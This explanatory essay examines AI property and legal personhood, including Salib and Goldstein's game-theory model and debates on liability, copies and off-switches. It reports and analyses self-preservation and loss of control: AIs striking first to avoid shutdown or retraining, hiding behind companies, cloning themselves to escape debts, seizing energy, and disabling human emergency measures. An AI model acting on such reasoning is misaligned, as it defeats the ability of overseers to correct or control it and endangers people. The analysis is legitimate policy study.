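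A public register may list a company without revealing that an AI controls it. *Algorithmic Entities* warns that programs could use companies to hide what they are while accumulating wealth, and predicts that they would do best in crime, where they have the greatest advantage over people. Secrecy would protect an AI's holdings for a time, but if customers honoured the company's title to its property only because they thought people controlled it, they might stop when they learned that an AI did.

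A trust would give an AI less control, because a trustee, either a person or a company, would hold the money and have to spend it under the trust's terms. In the United States, people can leave money in trust for the care of a pet, which cannot own anything, and a similar trust might pay for an AI's computing power. The AI would depend on someone else to take a dishonest trustee to court.

### A statute

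In June 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times*. Brakel notes in *Should AIs be people too?* (2026) that Milei also saw risks in letting AIs use independent judgement in unpredictable environments. No AI system had legal personhood as of November 2026, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

In principle, a statute could meet all four conditions. A register could show which AI held what, courts could punish theft, the AI would win disputes whenever it was the registered owner, and a prominent law could lead many people to start honouring the AI's title at the same time. But legislators can repeal the statute, and AI property has little public support. In a June 2026 poll that Brakel cites, 77% of registered voters thought AI should always be a tool under human control, and only 11% thought advanced systems should eventually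 be eligible for rights or personhood.

An AI's statutory title to money is worth little unless people would keep honouring it when they could gain by taking the money back. Salib and Goldstein argue that they would, because people would lose more by ending trade with AIs than they could seize.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, consider AI systems that can reason about what others will do and whose goals partly conflict with people's. The systems need not be conscious. They are moderately powerful, with some chance of escaping human control, but they could lose a fight.

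Under present law, an AI system is a company's property. If the system shares only 40% of the company's goals, the company does best to switch it off or retrain it, because a replacement that shares 80% would be worth much more. A system that expects this has a reason to strike first. The company gets the benefit of a shutdown, but the danger of retaliation falls on everyone who might take the company's side.

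Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players. Each can either attack, by trying to permanently disempower the other, or ignore it and pursue its own goals. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

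Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side ignores, and 1,000 instead of 0 if it attacks. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so no ownership convention can prevent the attacks. Hawk–dove becomes the same kind of game when V is larger than C. Salib and Goldstein accept that relations with AIs might instead resemble hawk–dove with C larger than V. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

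Threats of punishment would not help, since the AIs already expect destruction. A right against deletion or retraining might help, but only if the payoffs were favourable. Suppose this right guarantees 1,500 to an AI that obeys while people exploit it, and leaves people with 3,500. The AI then gets more by obeying than the 1,000 it would get by attacking, and people get more by exploiting it than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

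But if the payoff from a one-sided attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such bargain exists. People would have to give up more than 1,000 to satisfy the AI, and would then have less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. Because whatever the right gives to AIs is taken from people, AIs would also expect people to withdraw the right eventually.

Trade can make both sides better off. Suppose a seller values a good at 1, a buyer values it at 6, and the price is 3. If the sale goes through, each ends up with 3. Without a contract, each does better by cheating, so neither makes a deal. If each can sue the other for breach, both do better by keeping their word.

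An AI would need the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, all of which companies already have. A contract is worthless to a party that cannot keep its earnings, and if an AI could not sue, people could get whatever terms they liked by threatening to destroy it.

Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because whichever side broke it and won would control the courts. But courts can enforce small deals, such as trading computing time for a vaccine. In the model, each deal gives each side a payoff of 3, and the two sides can keep making deals as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 deals, each side has 5,001, more than the 5,000 it would get from a surprise attack.

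Peace is still not guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 if it attacks too and nothing if it doesn't. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights before AIs become dangerous, and perhaps as soon as AIs can benefit from them. Because people could take everything that weak AIs produce, paying them would be a real sacrifice, and so a more convincing sign of good faith than a promise.

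### How much trade the argument needs

The total of 5,001 ignores discounting, which gives later gains less weight than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of deals required, but it can also mean that no number of deals is enough. Suppose that after each deal there is a 1% chance that trade stops for good. The two sides would then expect an average of 100 deals, worth 300 to each side, far less than the 5,000 from an attack. For trade to be worth more than an attack, that chance would have to be below 0.06% per deal. If it stayed at 1%, each deal would have to bring each side more than 50.

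Salib and Goldstein also fix an attacker's total at 5,000, no matter how much it has already earned from trade. An attacker would more plausibly keep its earlier gains, so only the prospect of future trade could deter it. If both sides knew which deal would be the last, each would have a reason to attack before it, and then to attack even earlier in case the other did. Salib and Goldstein do say that peace depends on trade having no fixed end.

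Even when trade is worth more than an attack, an AI must be confident enough that people will trade too. If trade is worth 6,000 in total, the AI does better to trade only if it thinks people are more likely than not to trade. If trade is worth 14,000, a chance of more than one in ten is enough. Legal rights could raise an AI's confidence by showing what people intend.

Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade can reduce conflict. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings may not apply to humans and AI agents, because neither side in these cases could copy itself or retrain the other.

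Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people could, even if AIs did every job better. They give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do them, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. An AI that was short of advanced chips might likewise hire people to maintain its servers and save its computing power for other work. But an AI that was short of energy would have no reason to hire people, who need energy to live, and would do better to seize the energy supply and let them starve.

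Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. For example, the law could forbid AIs from improving their own abilities without human oversight, and from buying weapons or political influence. It could also require them to record how they use computing power. The penalty for a breach would depend on how much it helped the AI gain power, since the breach might not have harmed anyone yet. AIs would have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves.

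### Loss of control

Hoel and Aguirre argue that almost any right for AI would lead towards a "rights monster" that disempowers people. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, writes that rights exist to give their holders freedom from control, so giving them to AI means losing control of it. Companies have gained many of the rights of persons over several centuries, including the right to spend money on elections. He thinks an AI in charge of a company would get all of these rights at once and could then argue for more.

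To prevent this, Hoel and Aguirre want every AI system to be registered and under a person's control, and they want people to be able to read its decisions in court. Under those rules, an AI could hold resources only with someone's permission.

Salib and Goldstein take seriously the worry that property could make AIs more dangerous. In their model, a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so they argue that rights can at worst delay the attack. They admit that a delay could be disastrous if the AI used it to become too strong to resist, which is why they want rights to come with duties.

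The answer Salib and Goldstein give depends on an attack being nearly certain without rights. If people could keep such systems under control, or not build them, giving them property would create a new danger. Salib and Goldstein's claim that rights for weak AIs would do little harm is true largely by definition, because they count an AI that needs only some extra resources to become a serious threat as already moderately powerful. Legislators would have to decide which systems were weak without knowing what the systems could do with money.

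In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) respond to the worry about control with a legal argument. Governments can dissolve the companies they create, so they could dissolve one run by an AI. Even if an AI had a person's right to continue existing, Alexander and Simon think US law would allow an off-switch that suspended the system and saved its weights and current state, though permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

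Their argument shows that rights and an off-switch are legally compatible, but the switch could still be hard to use. *Algorithmic Entities* points out that companies can move quickly and easily from one country's rules to another's. Dissolving a company also does not stop the AI that ran it, which could keep working through another company.

### Companies with little to lose

In *Can AI Agents have Rights?*, Su and Teo (2026) present rights for AI as a counterweight to companies' power over AI systems. Brakel expects such rights to benefit companies instead, because a company could set up a separate AI entity, let it take risks the company would not take itself, and leave it to fail if things went wrong.

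Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank explains why this problem could be worse with AI than with ordinary companies, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). He treats AI personhood as a form of limited liability, under which people harmed by an entity can claim only what that entity owns. Because AI entities would be almost free to create, an owner could divide one business among many of them.

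Suppose an owner runs 100 agents in a single company that holds 100 units of money, and one agent does 50 units of harm. The company can pay in full. If each agent instead has its own company holding 1 unit, the victim gets 1 and bears the other 49, although the owner has set aside the same total. Zucca finds that most of the protection from liability remains even when each entity contains a few agents, so a rule requiring each entity to hold a minimum amount would do little good.

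Many entities would also run on the same model, so one defect could make them all fail together. If all 100 agents did 50 of harm on the same day, the owner's 100 would cover only 2% of the 5,000 total. Insurance normally works because few policyholders claim at once. The developer is in the best position to prevent a shared defect, but under current rules it bears only a small part of the harm.

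Zucca compares the developer to a bank that sells its loans to investors and so has less reason to check the borrowers. Regulators make such sellers keep at least 5% of the risk. He calculates that an AI developer would have to bear nearly all of the loss that the entities could not pay, or be liable for all the harm from its defects if nobody could observe its safety work.

Insurance rules would not solve the problem either. They typically require enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of outcomes, so a developer that prevented an even rarer failure might get almost no reward. Zucca proposes adding together the liability of all entities under one owner's control, making developers liable for defects, and requiring them to hold enough money to pay.

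These problems weaken one of the main arguments for AI property, that an AI with something to lose can pay for the harm it does and has a reason to avoid doing harm. They could also make people less willing to respect an AI's ownership. A shopkeeper gains little from a customer's ability to own money if the customer's debts fall on a company with no assets. Zucca's proposals would help with both problems, but the rule on combining liability requires a common owner, and the two-company arrangement is designed to leave no human owner.

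### Copies and deletion

Two copies of an agent could share a wallet's key or an account's password, so either could spend all the money before the other did. If they later acquired different goals, each could act as the rightful owner, as two butterflies did when both had been residents of the same hilltop. A rule that the possessor wins could not settle the copies' dispute, because both would possess the money.

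Salib and Goldstein avoid this problem by treating copies with the same goals as one player, provided that they can coordinate. Otherwise, the law could attach the title to something unique, such as an entry in a register. Company ownership already works this way, since the company remains the owner when its managers change. A copy would then have a claim only through its position in the company, and the company's rules would have to specify which copy was in charge.

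Copying also makes AIs harder to punish. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports a warning that AI-run companies could escape accountability by cloning themselves. An AI with large debts might start again in a new company and leave the old one to its creditors. Brakel adds that nobody knows whether losing money or facing a shutdown would deter an AI the way a fine or prison deters a person.

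Deletion threatens the AI's holdings differently, by shortening the time it has to trade. If an AI expects its developer to delete it in a year, it would earn 1,095 by making one deal a day worth 3, or 10,950 by making ten such deals a day. A surprise attack brings 5,000 in Salib and Goldstein's model, so only the AI making ten deals a day does better by staying peaceful. An AI might also care what happens after its deletion if a successor with the same goals could inherit its money.

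Suspending an AI does less damage than deleting it, because a suspended AI that expects to run again can also expect to trade again. An off-switch like the one Alexander and Simon describe could leave the AI's property intact while it was off, much as people in prison can still own a house. If the AI's owner could delete it at will, its property would be no more secure than a peculium, the property a Roman slave held with the master's permission, even if a register listed the AI as the holder.

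### AIs stronger than people

Much of the worry about AI property is about what people would do to AIs, but AIs might become the stronger side. They could then ignore any property convention, as the bullies do in Foley and colleagues' simulations, and leave people in the position of Hume's powerless creatures.

Salib and Goldstein think AIs would have reasons to keep the peace unless they were so powerful that they either could win a war at almost no risk and without destroying much that they wanted, or had no use for people's work.

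Salib and Goldstein illustrate the first point with a war between people and AIs that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% of the total from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that. If AIs grew strong enough to have a 95% chance of winning, they could expect 76% from a war and people could expect 4%. Both sides would then do better with peace only if people held between 4% and 24%. If people held 60%, the AIs would do better to attack unless people gave up the extra 36% or offered them enough in trade.

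Trade does not ensure that an AI will respect people's property. An AI may keep hiring people because its own time is more valuable, but it could take their savings and land and still pay them wages.

A comment on an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety* offers another reason for restraint. AIs that legally owned property would want the law to be stable, because their own titles would depend on it. If some AIs seized people's land, others might fear losing their own property. This reason is strongest if AIs have different goals and use the same courts and registers as people. It is weaker if they can agree to respect one another's property but not people's, as groups with different labels have often done.

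People could also try to ensure that AIs would not gain from a war. Salib and Goldstein suggest an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, since AIs need those chips far more than people do. If this raised the share of resources that a war would make useless to the AIs from 20% to 50%, AIs with a 95% chance of winning could expect to get 47.5% of all resources by fighting. People could then hold up to 52.5% without giving the AIs a reason to attack. The system would protect people only if the AIs could not disable it first.
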